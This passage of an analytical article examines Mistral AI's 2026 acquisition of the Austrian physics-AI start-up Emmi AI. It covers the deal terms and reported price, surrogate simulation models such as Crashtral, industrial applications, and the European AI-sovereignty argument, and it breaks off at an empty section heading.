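# Mistral's 2026 purchase of Emmi AI as a European industrial and sovereignty strategy

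## The deal and the two companies

On 19 May 2026 Mistral AI, a French developer of artificial intelligence models, announced that it had agreed to buy Emmi AI, an Austrian start-up. Emmi's software predicts how air flows around a design, how heat moves through it and where its material comes under stress. The start-up was seventeen months old and employed between 30 and 35 people. Mistral, founded in 2023, had bought one company before, the cloud software company Koyeb, in February 2026. Mistral said in *Emmi joins Mistral to accelerate the AI-native industry* (2026) that it aimed to become "the leading AI transformation partner for industrial enterprises", meaning the firm that manufacturers hire to rebuild their engineering and production around AI.

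### Mistral in May 2026

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris after working at DeepMind and Meta, two of the large American-owned AI laboratories. The company became known for its open-weight models. A language model's weights are the numbers set during training, stored in a very large file. Most of the leading American developers keep that file on their own servers and sell access to the model. Mistral publishes many of its models' weights under a licence, so that others can download and run them. The press often calls this open source, but the term is slightly loose because a company can release the weights and still keep its training data private. EQT Ventures, whose parent group manages a fund that has since invested in Mistral, describes the practical benefit to customers as the freedom to run, adapt and retrain the model without going through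 the company that made it.

Mistral raised €105 million in June 2023, within months of its founding, and €385 million that December. Sifted's *Mistral set to close funding round at €11.6bn valuation* (2025) put its 2024 round at €600 million and the company's value at €5.8 billion. In September 2025, eight months before buying the simulation company Emmi, Mistral raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, including the new money, according to *Mistral*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. ASML, a Mistral customer and the Dutch maker of machines that print computer chips, supplied €1.3 billion of that and became the largest shareholder.

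This made Mistral very large for a European company but quite small by American standards. In mid-2026 Daphné Leprince-Ringuet, who covers French technology for Sifted, compared it with its competitors. Anthropic had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and OpenAI $122 billion at $852 billion. On those figures, Anthropic was worth about seventy times Mistral's last valuation, and its newest round alone raised several times that valuation.

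The gap helps explain whom Mistral was selling to. 24matins' *Mistral AI accélère sur l’IA d’entreprise et la souveraineté européenne* (2026) described the company, which many people know for its chatbot, as a supplier that installs its tools inside large companies and public administrations, often on the client's own machines. The Reuters dispatch on the Emmi deal, by Marchandon and Howcroft, named ASML, the carmaker Stellantis, the water and waste company Veolia and the drone manufacturer Helsing among Mistral's clients. Mistral typically assembles several models for one client. One might check a production line for defects while another steers a robotic arm and a third processes logistics data.

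Mistral was also moving into data centres. It planned up to one gigawatt of capacity in Europe by 2030 under the name Mistral Compute, and earlier in 2026 it had borrowed $830 million for the first steps. The hyperscalers, a handful of very large cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, dominate this business. The AI stack is the industry's term for all the layers that an AI service needs: chips, data centres, models, software, and the people who make it work at the client's site. In May 2026 Mistral was trying to own more of those layers than a model developer usually does. Part of its pitch was sovereignty, the promise that a European client could use AI without a foreign supplier being able to cut it off, inspect its data or dictate terms.

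### What engineering simulation is

Engineers who design a car body, a turbine blade or a chip package want to know how it will behave before anyone builds it. The equations that govern flow, heat and deformation have long been known, but nobody can solve them exactly for a real shape, so engineers use a program called a solver to approximate the answer. The solver divides the object, or the air around it, into a mesh of small cells, often millions of them, and assigns each cell its own pressure, temperature or strain. Because every cell depends on its neighbours, the solver passes over the whole mesh repeatedly, correcting the values until they are consistent. If the process changes over time, it repeats this for each time step. The standard versions are computational fluid dynamics (CFD) for fluids and the finite element method (FEM) for structures that bend, stretch or break.

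The amount of computation rises steeply with detail. Halving the width of the cells in a three-dimensional mesh produces eight times as many cells. If the flow changes over time, the solver usually has to halve its time step too, which makes sixteen times the work. Engineers tend to use fine meshes for turbulent flows because small eddies affect the large flow. One run can take hours on a powerful computer, and a demanding one can take days or weeks. Before it starts, somebody has to prepare the geometry and build the mesh. If a designer then moves a wing mirror by two centimetres, the solver has to repeat the calculation from the start.

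A surrogate model avoids running the solver again for each new design. It is a neural network trained on finished solver runs, each of which pairs a design and its operating conditions with the solver's answer. Given a new design, it predicts the result in seconds. The Next Web's *Mistral buys Vienna’s Emmi AI to put physics into its industrial pitch* (2026) describes this as trading some resolution for a large gain in the speed at which engineers can try things out. The solver is still needed to produce the training examples, and a network is least trustworthy on designs unlike those it was trained on. Emmi and Mistral use "physics AI" to mean surrogates that are meant to serve whole families of designs rather than a single part. They also want to use them in digital twins, which are virtual models of a working machine or plant that sensor data keeps up to date. A solver that needs a day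 for each answer is too slow to keep such a twin in step with the machine.

### Emmi AI

Emmi came out of university research in Linz, an industrial city in Upper Austria. Its scientific founder, Johannes Brandstetter, studied physics in Vienna and did a doctorate in high-energy physics at CERN. According to Startupbusiness' *European AI hub*, which drew on the Austrian public broadcaster ORF, he then worked at Johannes Kepler University in Linz and at the University of Amsterdam. His mentors there were the machine-learning researchers Sepp Hochreiter and Max Welling. In 2023 Hochreiter brought him back to Linz from Microsoft Research. Emmi grew out of the simulation group at NXAI, an Austrian industrial AI laboratory that Hochreiter had co-founded.

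Brandstetter set up the company with Dennis Just, who became chief executive, and Miks Miķelsons, a Latvian entrepreneur. Emmi AI's *Imprint*, the legal notice on its website, dates the founding declaration to 4 December 2024. The month before, the team had introduced NeuralDEM, a model for the flow of grains and powders in industrial plants, which Emmi AI (2026) counts among its work. The founders therefore started with a research group and a working method, which helps explain the speed of what followed.

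On 25 April 2025 Emmi announced a €15 million seed round led by four venture capital firms, 3VC, Speedinvest, Serena and PUSH. Tech.eu's *Austria's Emmi AI raises €15M to bring real-time AI simulations* (2025) called it the largest seed investment an Austrian start-up had ever received. Later reports called it the country's largest funding round of 2025, which is a different claim, though both may be true. Tech.eu quoted Just as saying that simulations which had taken days or weeks "now run in seconds". The company cited AI weather forecasting as its inspiration, because neural networks there had already learned to imitate computationally demanding physical models. Its name honours Emmy Noether, whose mathematics underlies much of modern physics. NXAI kept a stake, and CEE Legal Matters listed it as a shareholder at the time of the seed round.

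Emmi was almost certainly based in Linz, where it has its registered office at Bürgerstraße 6 and the regional court keeps its company registration. Marchandon and Howcroft's Reuters dispatch called it "Vienna-based", and both The Next Web and The Decoder's *Mistral AI acquires Viennese physical AI startup Emmi AI* took the location from Reuters. Tech.eu's funding database also lists the company under Vienna, although a 2025 Tech.eu article placed it in Linz. The Reuters dispatch probably made a mistake that other outlets copied.

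Emmi AI had its legal seat and academic base in Linz, but its specialists were dispersed. The company reported having more than 30 people of eleven nationalities in eight locations. Its recruitment page listed Paris and Linz as the main places of work and described Linz as "easily accessible from Vienna", while the takeover announcement described a team in Austria, Germany and Lithuania. Latvia's investment agency celebrated the sale of a "Latvian-co-founded" company.

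### Terms and price

On 19 May, the two companies announced a definitive agreement, the binding contract that comes before a change of ownership. Mistral's own pages give later dates, 23 May on its announcement and 22 May in a later post. But Emmi published its statement on 19 May, Reuters reported the deal the same day, and LIAA's *Mistral AI acquires Latvian-co-founded physics AI platform Emmi AI* (2026), on the Latvian agency's website, carries the press release under that date.

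Under the agreement, Emmi's founders and whole team were to join Mistral's Science group, which develops models, and its Applied AI group, which puts them to work at clients. Brandstetter was to become vice president of AI for Science, leading research on industrial engineering and basic physics, while Just and Miķelsons were to handle client relations. Linz became an official Mistral office alongside Paris, London, Amsterdam, Munich, San Francisco and Singapore, and Brandstetter expected the workforce to grow from 30 to 50. Elisabeth Zehetner, the Austrian state secretary responsible for start-ups, argued in Invest in Austria's *Mistral AI acquires Austrian AI startup Emmi AI* (2026) that the country was gaining an AI hub and not merely selling a company, but that it would benefit only if the expertise and growth stayed in the region.

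Neither company announced the closing date, but the evidence points to late May. DORDA, the law firm that advised Emmi and its founders, wrote that the team would join Mistral "upon closing", and both companies said that the team would join in May. Mistral AI's *Physics AI research that's shaping the industry*, published on 27 May 2026, already described Emmi's work as "now part of Mistral". Tech.eu's *Mistral acquires Austria's Emmi AI* said the team would join "later this year", which is hard to reconcile with the companies' wording.

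The companies also did not disclose the price. French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Buys Vienna's Emmi AI In +€300M Bid* gives the most specific figure, close to €300 million in cash and shares. It relied on unnamed sources, and its headline and text do not quite agree on whether the price was above or below that figure. Invest in Austria, a state agency, cited insiders who spoke of hundreds of millions, and Startupbusiness reported rumours of a similar amount, mostly as a share swap. These reports may well come from the same few people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

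It seems safe to say that Mistral paid hundreds of millions of euros, and about €300 million is a reasonable working estimate. That is twenty times what Emmi had raised, and €8 million to €10 million per employee. It is also about 2.6 per cent of Mistral's valuation at the time, so the purchase was serious for Mistral, but the company's survival did not depend on it.

If much of the payment was in shares, the value of the deal to the sellers has changed since. In September 2026 Mistral raised a further €3 billion. Its lawyers at Orrick (2026) put its valuation at more than €21 billion including the new money, or about €18 billion without it. If the sellers received their shares at the 2025 valuation of €11.7 billion, each €100 of shares would have been worth about €150 by the autumn, ignoring any shares Mistral issued in between. The companies have not disclosed the share price they used,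 and the sellers may have had to accept a higher one because a new funding round was expected. Still, a price reported in May could differ widely from an estimate made in December, and both could be right.

### Three readings of the deal

Mistral presents the purchase as a commercial step that lets it add engineering simulation to the AI systems it already builds for manufacturers. Wolfgang Hattmannsdorfer, the Austrian economics minister, described it as part of a larger effort to build a European AI industry that makes the continent "less reliant on the United States and China". A sceptic could argue that Mistral has fallen behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in general-purpose models and is retreating to a market where it does not have to compete with them directly.

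## The commercial case: a wider service for industrial clients

Mistral sold AI to manufacturers before it bought Emmi, and the commercial case for the deal is that Emmi filled the largest gap in that service. The earlier offer centred on Forge, a platform Mistral launched in March 2026. A client uses Forge to train one of Mistral's models further on internal documents and records, and corrects the result against its own tests. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models* described the platform as a challenge to the hyperscalers. Mistral's *Build AI models that know your enterprise* shows users including ASML, the telecoms manufacturer Ericsson and the European Space Agency.

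Mistral also adapted vision models to find defects on production lines, and it placed staff with clients to help choose applications and a base model, which Mistral and the client then trained together. Robot control was probably the least developed part of the offer. Mistral had client projects in this area, but Wang (2026), in *Mistral Robotics model puts France's industrial AI push in focus*, reported the company's first navigation model for robots only in July, after the deal.

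These products handle text, pictures and code, but none of them can predict whether a bracket will crack. In May, Mensch argued that AI was already good at automating office work and programming, but that other engineers "are underserved", and he blamed the solver, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Vibe, expands into industrial AI* (2026). If an engineer spends an hour preparing a simulation, twelve hours waiting for it to run and another hour on the results, a language model that did all the preparation and reporting would save two of the fourteen hours. A surrogate that produced results in seconds would save almost all of the other twelve, so the engineer could run another simulation the same morning.

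The deal also made selling easier. As a start-up of about thirty people, Emmi had to win each manufacturer's trust, pass its security review and obtain its simulation files. Mistral had presumably done much of that already at the companies that used its language models.

### Three uses of physics AI

Mistral (2026) says an engineer might use the technology to improve a product, the tools and process that make it, or a machine that is already running.

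In product design, an aerodynamicist working on an airliner's wing today draws each variant in computer-aided design (CAD) software and queues it for the solver. Cluster time, solver licences and the shortage of specialists limit the number of runs, so the team tests a handful of shapes and settles for one that is good enough. That shape may have more drag than one the team never tested, because at cruising speed the air over parts of the wing moves faster than sound, and a small change of shape can shift the resulting shock wave and increase the drag. In December 2025, Emmi's researchers presented a dataset of about 30,000 simulations of three-dimensional wings in this range of speeds, each with its own shape and airflow. Mistral AI counts the dataset among the foundations of its physics work. With a surrogate trained on such data, the aerodynamicist could score thousands of shapes in the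 time one solver run takes, and send only the best dozen to the solver. Mistral also wants models that propose shapes themselves.

How much a surrogate saves depends on how many variants the team wants to see, because every training example requires a solver run. If a surrogate needs 500 runs and the team would only have looked at 40 shapes, simulating the 40 takes less computation. If the team wants to look at 5,000, or expects to design similar wings for years, the surrogate saves a lot of computation. This is a good reason for Mistral to prefer models that serve a whole family of designs, because many projects can then share the same training runs.

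Tooling gets less attention but could matter as much. To make a plastic housing, a machine injects molten plastic into a steel mould, where it cools and shrinks. Engineers have to decide where the plastic enters, where the cooling channels run, and how hot and how fast to inject. These choices affect one another, but simulating every combination takes too long, so engineers tend to settle the mould first and tune the settings afterwards. If the part warps, the toolmaker may have to recut the steel. With a surrogate, an engineer could vary the channels and settings together and see the likely warping before anyone cuts the steel. Mistral expects less scrap and a quicker start to stable production. When Mistral announced the purchase, Brandstetter listed injection moulding among the problems Emmi had worked on.

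A digital twin could help clients run equipment such as a gas turbine. The turbine's designers calculated the temperature throughout each blade, but the operator has readings from a limited number of sensors and cannot repeat that calculation each time the load changes. Operators therefore tend to do maintenance on a fixed schedule or when an alarm sounds. A surrogate could use the live readings to estimate the temperature throughout each blade every few seconds. The operator could then predict how an evening at higher load would affect the blades before raising the load, and could postpone replacing them after a year of light wear.

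By December 2026 these uses had reached different stages, with product design furthest along. On 3 December Mistral announced Mistral Crash Dynamics, nicknamed Crashtral, which predicts how a vehicle deforms in a frontal crash. Mistral called it its first physics foundation model, meaning one trained broadly enough for many clients to adapt, so Mistral had no equivalent for wings, moulds or turbines. The model for industrial processes was NeuralDEM, which simulates granular flow. Emmi AI had made it open source in September 2025, but it was more research than product.

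Digital twins were still partly at the research stage. Mistral's *Hallo, Deutschland!* (2026) describes a project with the Technical University of Munich that combines live wind-tunnel measurements with earlier CFD runs to predict a car's aerodynamics in real time. In October, Mistral did release a related product, Timestral, a family of models that forecast sensor readings. They learn patterns in past readings and do not model the physics behind them. They can run without a graphics processor, and the largest takes 140 milliseconds on a server CPU to forecast a day ahead.

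Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026) gives the example of a pump in a working plant. Timestral monitors the pump's vibration, temperature and pressure and flags an anomaly. A language-model agent, a model that carries out a task over several steps, then searches past sensor data for similar failures. It starts further agents to search the maintenance records, shift logs and manuals for a cause, and drafts a diagnosis with the evidence attached. A physics surrogate could add estimates of what the sensors can't measure, such as the temperature at a point where a sensor can't be mounted.

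### Mistral for Industrial Engineering

Mistral launched the combined product at its AI Now Summit in Paris on 28 May 2026, nine days after the two companies announced the deal. Mistral's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026) presents Mistral for Industrial Engineering as a combination of physics models, engineering expertise and robotics. The physics models sit alongside the rest of the company's range:

- language models that can also read images
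- tools for training and customising models
- software for designing and monitoring multi-step workflows
- Vibe, an agent for office work and programming
- private computing infrastructure
- Mistral's own specialists

Given the nine days, the launch mostly involved packaging what Mistral or Emmi already had. The Next Web's *Mistral launches Industrial Engineering AI with Airbus, BMW and EDF* noted that Mistral had disclosed neither contract values nor the scope of deployment. "On sale" here seems to mean that a manufacturer can commission the product as a project rather than order a finished program and install it.

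The language model and the physics model work together through tool calling. The language model writes a structured request that names a program and supplies the inputs. Ordinary software runs that program and returns the numbers to the language model, which decides what to do next. The program could be a surrogate, a CAD package or a conventional solver. When Mistral announced the purchase, it said it was already working on agents that could use existing engineering tools. Connectors, a feature in Mistral's list of releases for May, lets a client link its data and tools to a model and require a person's approval before a call goes ahead.

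Mensch described the result as "delegation loops", in which language and physics models together help design better objects. Other companies have the same idea. Siemens, which sells simulation software, describes agents that fetch a design from the product database, choose the right simulation, set it up, run the solver and write the report, while a human engineer directs the process. Mistral's distinctive offer, if it has one, is the fast physics model and the client's control over the whole system.

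That control depends on where the software runs. According to Mistral's *Turn what only your engineers know into a lasting edge*, a client can train and run the models on its own premises, in a private cloud or at the edge, on computers close to the machines. A partnership between Mistral and the data-software company Cloudera extends this to air-gapped sites, which have no connection to outside networks.

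Physics models suit such places because they are small. Crashtral's largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, compared with about a trillion for Mistral Large 4, the language model whose weights Mistral released in late October. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Mistral AI Releases Crashtral, a 1.5B Crash Simulation Foundation Model* that a single data-centre graphics processor can predict one moment of a crash in nine seconds on a mesh of 20 million points. The language model needs more hardware, so a client that wants everything in its own building has to buy servers for it or accept a smaller model.

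### One design task, step by step

Suppose a carmaker wants to cut two kilograms from the steel rails behind a car's front bumper without making a frontal crash more dangerous. With the full stack, the work would go roughly as follows.

1. The engineer states the goal and the limits. A language model collects the specification, the history of earlier changes and the relevant CAD files. Mistral offers this now.
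2. An agent draws variants, with thinner steel here or a different fold there, and turns each into a mesh. This is mostly a promise. In October Mistral and the chipmaker Nvidia announced that they would work on automated steps from CAD to simulation. Lample had said in May that Large 4 would bring more ability in fluid dynamics and computer-aided design, but when Mistral launched the model in October it gave most prominence to coding, cybersecurity, finance and law.
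3. The agent sends each mesh to Crashtral with the impact speed. Crashtral returns the movement of every point and the stress and strain in the sheet metal. Customers have started to evaluate it on their own crash data, but it is an early preview. Mistral plans to release the weights in January 2027 and to offer adaptation through Forge after that. All its training crashes were head-on impacts with a rigid wall at 56.3 kilometres an hour, so nobody should rely on it for a side impact.
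4. The agent ranks the variants, alters the best ones and tries again. Mistral and Nvidia are still developing this closed loop. They also have yet to build the benchmarks that would show whether agents complete such multi-step work correctly.
5. The few surviving designs go to the conventional solver, which needs up to a day for the most detailed crash models. Carmakers already have this software. Connecting an agent to it is likely to be a job for Mistral's staff and the client's.
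6. The engineer checks the solver's results against the requirements and signs off the design, and the company crashes real prototypes. Mistral does not propose to remove either step.

In December 2026, the carmaker could buy help with the documents and try out the crash model. Its engineers still did most of the drawing and meshing and decided what to try next. For a wing or a mould, the carmaker would have to commission a surrogate model trained largely on its own solver runs.

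Dotson (2026), in *Mistral introduces Crashtral to bring physics AI simulations to automotive engineering*, quotes Brandstetter as saying that car development could fall "from three years to two years". Brandstetter also estimated that crash simulation takes up about 30 per cent of the time between first design and production. Thirty per cent of three years is just under eleven months, so saving a full year would mean eliminating all crash simulation time and slightly more. A year looks like the upper limit, since the solver still runs at the end of the process. Even a saving of three or four months would be worth a great deal to a carmaker.

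### Staff, Linz and Munich

Much of the service is the team Mistral sends to clients: deployment strategists who run the project, applied AI engineers who build the application, and applied AI scientists who do the more advanced modelling. The team agrees with the client on how to measure success, checks whether the client's data is ready, adapts the models, and then connects them to the client's systems. According to an advertisement for Mistral's engineering team, reposted by JobsGlitch, the recruit will run pilots and hands-on workshops, work with the client's security staff, and persuade its engineers to use the tools. This work is close to consulting, and it lets Mistral learn how a particular manufacturer judges a simulation, which an outside software vendor might never find out. It is also expensive, and revenue will grow only as fast as the payroll unless work for one client makes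 the next project quicker.

The purchase gives Mistral a site in Linz where physics AI specialists already work. In *Mistral AI*, the Austrian trade magazine INDUSTRIEMAGAZIN took the purchase as a sign that Europe's best chance in AI lies in mechanical engineering and production, not in chatbots.

Munich puts Mistral closer to its customers. Mistral already listed the city among its offices in May, and on 28 September it opened what it calls a hub there, with research teams for physics and industrial AI and applied engineers who work directly with clients. BMW, which is working with Mistral on crash simulation, has its headquarters in the city. Mistral is also working from Munich with Siemens Energy, which makes turbines and grid equipment. Mistral told its German audience that it was coming as a long-term partner, not a software vendor, which fits the way it staffs its projects.

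### The argument from proprietary data

Mistral says it chose Germany because German manufacturers have accumulated data and process knowledge over generations, which is also its main argument for the whole strategy. General-purpose models learn largely from public text, images and code, and every large developer can get much the same material. Crash simulations, turbine tests and records of failed mouldings are on the manufacturers' own servers. A model trained on one manufacturer's data should do that manufacturer's work better than a general model. But a manufacturer with unreleased designs to protect will allow the training only if the data stays under its control. A supplier with open weights and staff on site can accept that condition, unlike one that only sells access to a model on its own servers.

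Patience (2026), an analyst at the research firm Futurum, finds this reasonable for aerospace, cars and chips in *Mistral AI Shifts to Full-Stack Strategy With Vibe and Industrial AI*. Futurum's survey of 838 decision-makers found that industrial companies rank data control and security among their top concerns. The firm does business with technology companies, including some he discusses. His main reservation is that physics AI accurate enough for safety-critical work is hard to build, and Mistral has yet to show that it can scale Emmi's models across many clients' systems.

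Crashtral provides some evidence that a client's data matters. Razzaq reports that on a pickup truck absent from its training, the model's error in predicting movement was 106.2 millimetres. After fine-tuning, or further training, on 100 simulations of that truck, the error fell to 16.9 millimetres. A carmaker runs thousands of simulations while developing a vehicle, so it could easily supply 100. However, the truck was a public model, so the test shows the value of data about the particular vehicle, whoever owns it. The same research found that one model trained on many vehicles can outperform models each trained on a single vehicle. The best approach therefore seems to be broad training on crashes, which Mistral can supply, followed by fine-tuning on a little of the client's own data.

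The argument holds only if the manufacturer's data is usable. Engineers kept old simulations to settle design questions, not to train networks, and they may have deleted the failures that would be most useful for training. eWeek's *Mistral Forge Gives Enterprises a New Way to Build Custom AI Models* describes custom training as suited to companies with large budgets, well-organised data and technical staff, and cites analysts who expected limited adoption at first. This may be less of an obstacle for aerospace companies and carmakers than for others, because they have run simulations for decades.

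The commercial case also depends on competitors not offering the same service by other means. A general language model from an American laboratory can also call a solver or a surrogate if the client connects it to one. Patience expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to compete by offering their own sovereign clouds and on-premises products. Mistral's advantage would then have to come from better physics models and from its people, because its rivals could also promise to leave data where it is.

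It is less clear how much of the benefit goes to Mistral. The company promises that clients keep their data and the model trained on it. If it keeps that promise, it cannot use one carmaker's crash results to improve the model it sells to the next. Yet when it announced the purchase, it said the deal would speed up its own research by "leveraging unique industrial data". The two statements are compatible only if some clients agree to share. Otherwise Mistral can bring only its methods, its staff's experience and whatever it learns from public data to the next job. Those are useful, but the manufacturers keep the advantage that comes from their data.

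Finally, Mistral has to spread the cost of the broad training over enough customers. Crashtral's training data covers one type of crash and took about 12 million processor-core hours to produce. In May Mistral wrote that the same class of model would transfer from aerospace to chips to energy once retrained on the relevant physics. In December Brandstetter cautioned, in Dotson's account, that one model may be difficult to use across many fields, and a model that is good at car crashes may be a poor fit for semiconductors or aircraft. If both are right, each field needs its own large set of simulations before the first client's data is of much use. Mistral would need several paying manufacturers in each field to cover that cost.

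## The sovereignty case: a European model between the United States and China

Governments and some commentators think the purchase would make European industry less dependent on American and Chinese AI. On this view, the deal could be good for Europe even if Mistral earned little from it.

FrenchWeb, a French technology news site, presented the purchase as a response to the United States and China from the start. Its May 2026 article was headlined *Face aux États-Unis et à la Chine, Mistral cherche son propre modèle d'IA* ("Faced with the United States and China, Mistral is looking for its own AI model"). In French as in English, "model" can mean a neural network or a way of organising a business. The second meaning fits better because Mistral had been releasing neural networks since 2023. On that reading, the claim is that Europe needs its own way of developing and selling AI, and that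 Emmi is part of it.

### What Europe is being compared with

In the United States, a few companies own or finance most of the AI stack. Google designs chips, runs data centres, trains the Gemini models and can offer them to everyone who uses its search engine or office software. Amazon and Microsoft run the two largest clouds and have invested in the developers whose models they sell. The market-research firm Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that these three companies held about 70 per cent of the European cloud market, and all European providers together about 15 per cent. Amazon told investors in February 2026 that it expected to invest about $200 billion that year across its whole business, more than fifty times the €3 billion Mistral raised in September.

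Mistral may find its rivals' distribution harder to match than their money. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l'industrie de l'IA* (2026) reports that on 6 October, the day Mistral presented its Large 4 model, OpenAI extended its partnership with Atlassian, whose software many companies use to track projects. Staff at those companies get OpenAI's models inside a tool they already use, while Mistral usually has to persuade a client to start something new.

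Nvidia supplies the processors on which most developers train and run their models. Google, the main exception, trains Gemini on its own chips. Nvidia's revenue passed $200 billion in the year to January 2026. European developers have no local supplier of comparable processors, so Gerut (2026), in *'Getting control where we can'*, contrasted Europe's wish for sovereign AI with its dependence on the United States for most of its chips. Nvidia is also a shareholder in Mistral.

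China is trying to build the whole AI stack at home. Alibaba is probably the clearest case, since it designs chips, runs a large cloud and publishes the open-weight Qwen models. In February 2025 it promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about €50 billion at the time) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. The state had set up a 344 billion yuan chip investment fund in 2024. American export controls, in force since 2022, also pushed Chinese companies towards domestic chips by restricting what Nvidia could sell them. China leads in open-weight models, and FrenchWeb names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai as the developers against which all others are measured.

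### The argument in four steps

FrenchWeb, Mistral and the Austrian government each supply parts of the same argument. Put together, it goes like this:

1. Europe cannot match American spending on general-purpose AI.
2. Europe cannot copy China's state-led effort to build every layer at home.
3. Europe's strength is its manufacturers and the data they hold.
4. Europe should therefore build specialised AI for those manufacturers and keep it under European control.

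Europe has not matched American spending and shows little sign of doing so. Mistral describes its September round as the largest equity raise ever by a private European technology company, but Anthropic's round earlier in the year was nearly twenty times as large. Whether Europe can close the gap is a matter of judgement. The EU's economy produces roughly €18 trillion a year, so a sum the size of Anthropic's round would be about 0.3 per cent of one year's output. The money exists, but few European investors put it into companies at this stage.

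The purchase of Emmi makes more sense given that surrogate models are far smaller than the leading language models and learn from solver runs, which ordinary processors can produce. A company with €3 billion can afford to be among the best in the world at building surrogate models, but it is much less clear that it can afford to do the same with general-purpose models.

The comparison with China rests mostly on judgement. Calling China's model "state-led" is only partly right, because Alibaba and DeepSeek are private companies, though the state directs money and demand towards domestic suppliers. Europe would find this hard to imitate. Its industrial policy is divided among 27 governments, EU law limits the subsidies they may give, and its companies already run on American cloud services, which China largely kept out. But these constraints are political, and Europe could loosen some of them.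 The proposed EU rules on public purchasing of cloud services, described below, are a small step towards China's approach.

World Bank figures indicate that manufacturing matters more to Europe than to the United States, accounting for roughly 15 per cent of the EU's output and 10 per cent of America's. European manufacturers also have simulation files, each of which is a possible training example for an AI model. According to Advantage Austria's *Mistral AI is taking over Emmi AI*, carmakers need between 50,000 and 100,000 crash simulations before a new vehicle can go into production.

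China complicates this step, however, because manufacturing accounts for about a quarter of its GDP, a much larger share than in the EU, and its factories make more cars than the EU's do. If data from factories and engineering departments is what matters, China should have more of it, and its developers can also train small specialised models. So the argument shows at most that Europe has an advantage over the United States. To extend it to China, one would have to argue that European data is better or that European manufacturers are reluctant to give theirs to a Chinese supplier. The second is probably the stronger argument.

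The first of the conclusion's two judgements, that Europe should specialise, is older than the deal. In a study of European start-ups, Ifri (2025), a French institute for international relations, asked whether specialising by sector was the continent's main asset and noted that the trend towards smaller models suited this approach. Mistral has not fully accepted the idea, since it still trains large general models. FrenchWeb defends that choice because having its own competitive model gives Mistral more freedom to adapt its products to clients' needs.

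The second judgement, that the specialised AI should be under European control, does not follow from the first. A German carmaker could buy a crash model from an American software company and run it on its own premises. To prefer a European supplier, it would have to believe that the American one might someday impose worse terms, withdraw updates or come under political pressure. President Trump's trade war, his threats to annex Greenland and his promises to shield American technology companies from foreign regulation have made this easier to believe, but it is unclear how much a carmaker would pay to avoid the risk.

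Chinese open-weight models complicate this part of the argument. Once a manufacturer has downloaded the weights, the developer can neither cut off access nor read the manufacturer's data. A Chinese model on a server in Stuttgart therefore meets the usual definition of AI sovereignty fairly well. FrenchWeb also says that openness alone no longer sets Mistral apart, given the progress of Chinese developers. A European supplier can still offer what a download does not include, such as on-site staff, a contract under European law, and some assurance about how it trained the model and whether there will be a next version. The problem is smaller for physics models for now, because a manufacturer looking for a crash model has fewer ready-made ones to download.

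### Who else holds this view

In Mistral AI's programme for European AI, Mensch warns that Europeans have become "increasingly reliant on foreign dominance", with dangers that include surveillance, economic decline and strategic weakness. Mensch then names Europe's "industrial champions" as an asset that could push AI forward. Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *Mistral lève 3 milliards d'euros pour imposer l'IA souveraine* that Mistral presented sovereign AI as a new technological frontier when it raised its €3 billion.

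Mistral gains if governments and companies accept the sovereignty argument. Szczepanski (2026), in *Mistral AI: Sovereignty as a Business Model*, argues that the company has turned a technical constraint, its lack of power compared with the leaders, into a commercial advantage. The Next Web similarly attributed Mistral's protection against competitors to European industrial groups and "European policy sensibilities". These points don't make the argument wrong, but they are reasons to look for support from people with less commercial interest in it.

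The German digital ministry invited Mensch to a summit panel with the heads of the software company SAP and the telecoms operator Orange. The ministry's description of the panel, BMDS's *Europe*, links AI sovereignty to turning start-ups into global champions and transforming industry.

Austria had the most direct interest in the sale. Hattmannsdorfer, the economics minister, welcomed it in May as a way to reduce reliance on the United States and China. On 22 July he visited Emmi in Linz with Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation. *Hattmannsdorfer und Pröll* (2026), the ministry's press release on the APA-OTS news service, ties the visit to Industrial Strategy 2035, a government programme meant to return Austria to the world's ten leading industrial nations. Hattmannsdorfer took Mistral's investment as proof of the quality of Austrian research. He also said that Austria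 should develop the technologies of the future, use them in its own industry and export them.

Those aims fit together less well than the press release suggests. Austria keeps the laboratory, the jobs and the link with the university, but Emmi's models now belong to a company in Paris, which decides what to do with them. A sale can therefore strengthen European control of a technology while weakening Austria's. Zehetner, the state secretary for start-ups, seems to have recognized this when she described the benefit as conditional on the expertise and growth staying in the region.

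Advantage Austria, the country's trade-promotion organisation, went further than the ministers. It called the deal a substantial investment in Europe's independence from American AI and wrote that Emmi had consciously decided to look for a European partner. It also wrote that there were "almost certainly higher offers", but named no bidder or amount. If Emmi's owners turned down more money from an American buyer, that would be strong evidence that they cared about sovereignty, but a supposition in a promotional article is weak evidence that any such offer existed.

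The people who sold the company gave more practical reasons. One of Emmi's leaders, quoted by TahawulTech, valued Mistral for its scientists, applied staff, corporate customers and "the compute we need". During the ministers' visit, Brandstetter praised Austrian research and industry but said it was crucial that companies like Emmi could also find finance as they grow. Brandstetter was a founder who had just sold, so the need for finance seems to have been part of the reason for the sale.

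Oliver Holle, who runs Emmi's investor Speedinvest, was more explicit in an interview with the Austrian daily Kurier. *Investor über KI* (Dax, 2026) puts the rumoured price at €330 million, a little above the French estimate. Holle said that Emmi was preparing its next large funding round, which is when corporate buyers tend to appear, because they expect to pay much more once the round is done. He added that Europe has far too few investors for rounds of that size, so the money usually comes from America, Asia or the Gulf. He conceded that this might be a geopolitical problem, but said that founders take a pragmatic view of it.

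Speedinvest also took a pragmatic view. It helped keep Emmi in European hands, but within a few weeks of that deal it sold another of its companies, the German firm Ona, to the American company OpenAI, probably for a similar price. Ona provides secure environments for writing software with AI.

A more modest version of the sovereignty case is easier to defend. Emmi was already European, so the purchase did not give Europe a capability it lacked. Without it, Emmi would probably have raised money from a foreign-led group of investors or sold itself to another company, quite possibly an American one. Mistral's offer kept about thirty specialists in a European company at a stage when promising start-ups often leave. This benefits Europe, though considerably less than independence from American AI would.

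Holle also agreed with the part of the argument about specialisation. He would not bet much on more large developers of language models emerging. He saw room for new world leaders in AI for physical, chemical and biological processes, among other fields, and thought Europe could still compete there. He has invested in such companies and so has an interest in this view, but he had also invested in Ona and could have argued for a different one.

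### The policy behind it

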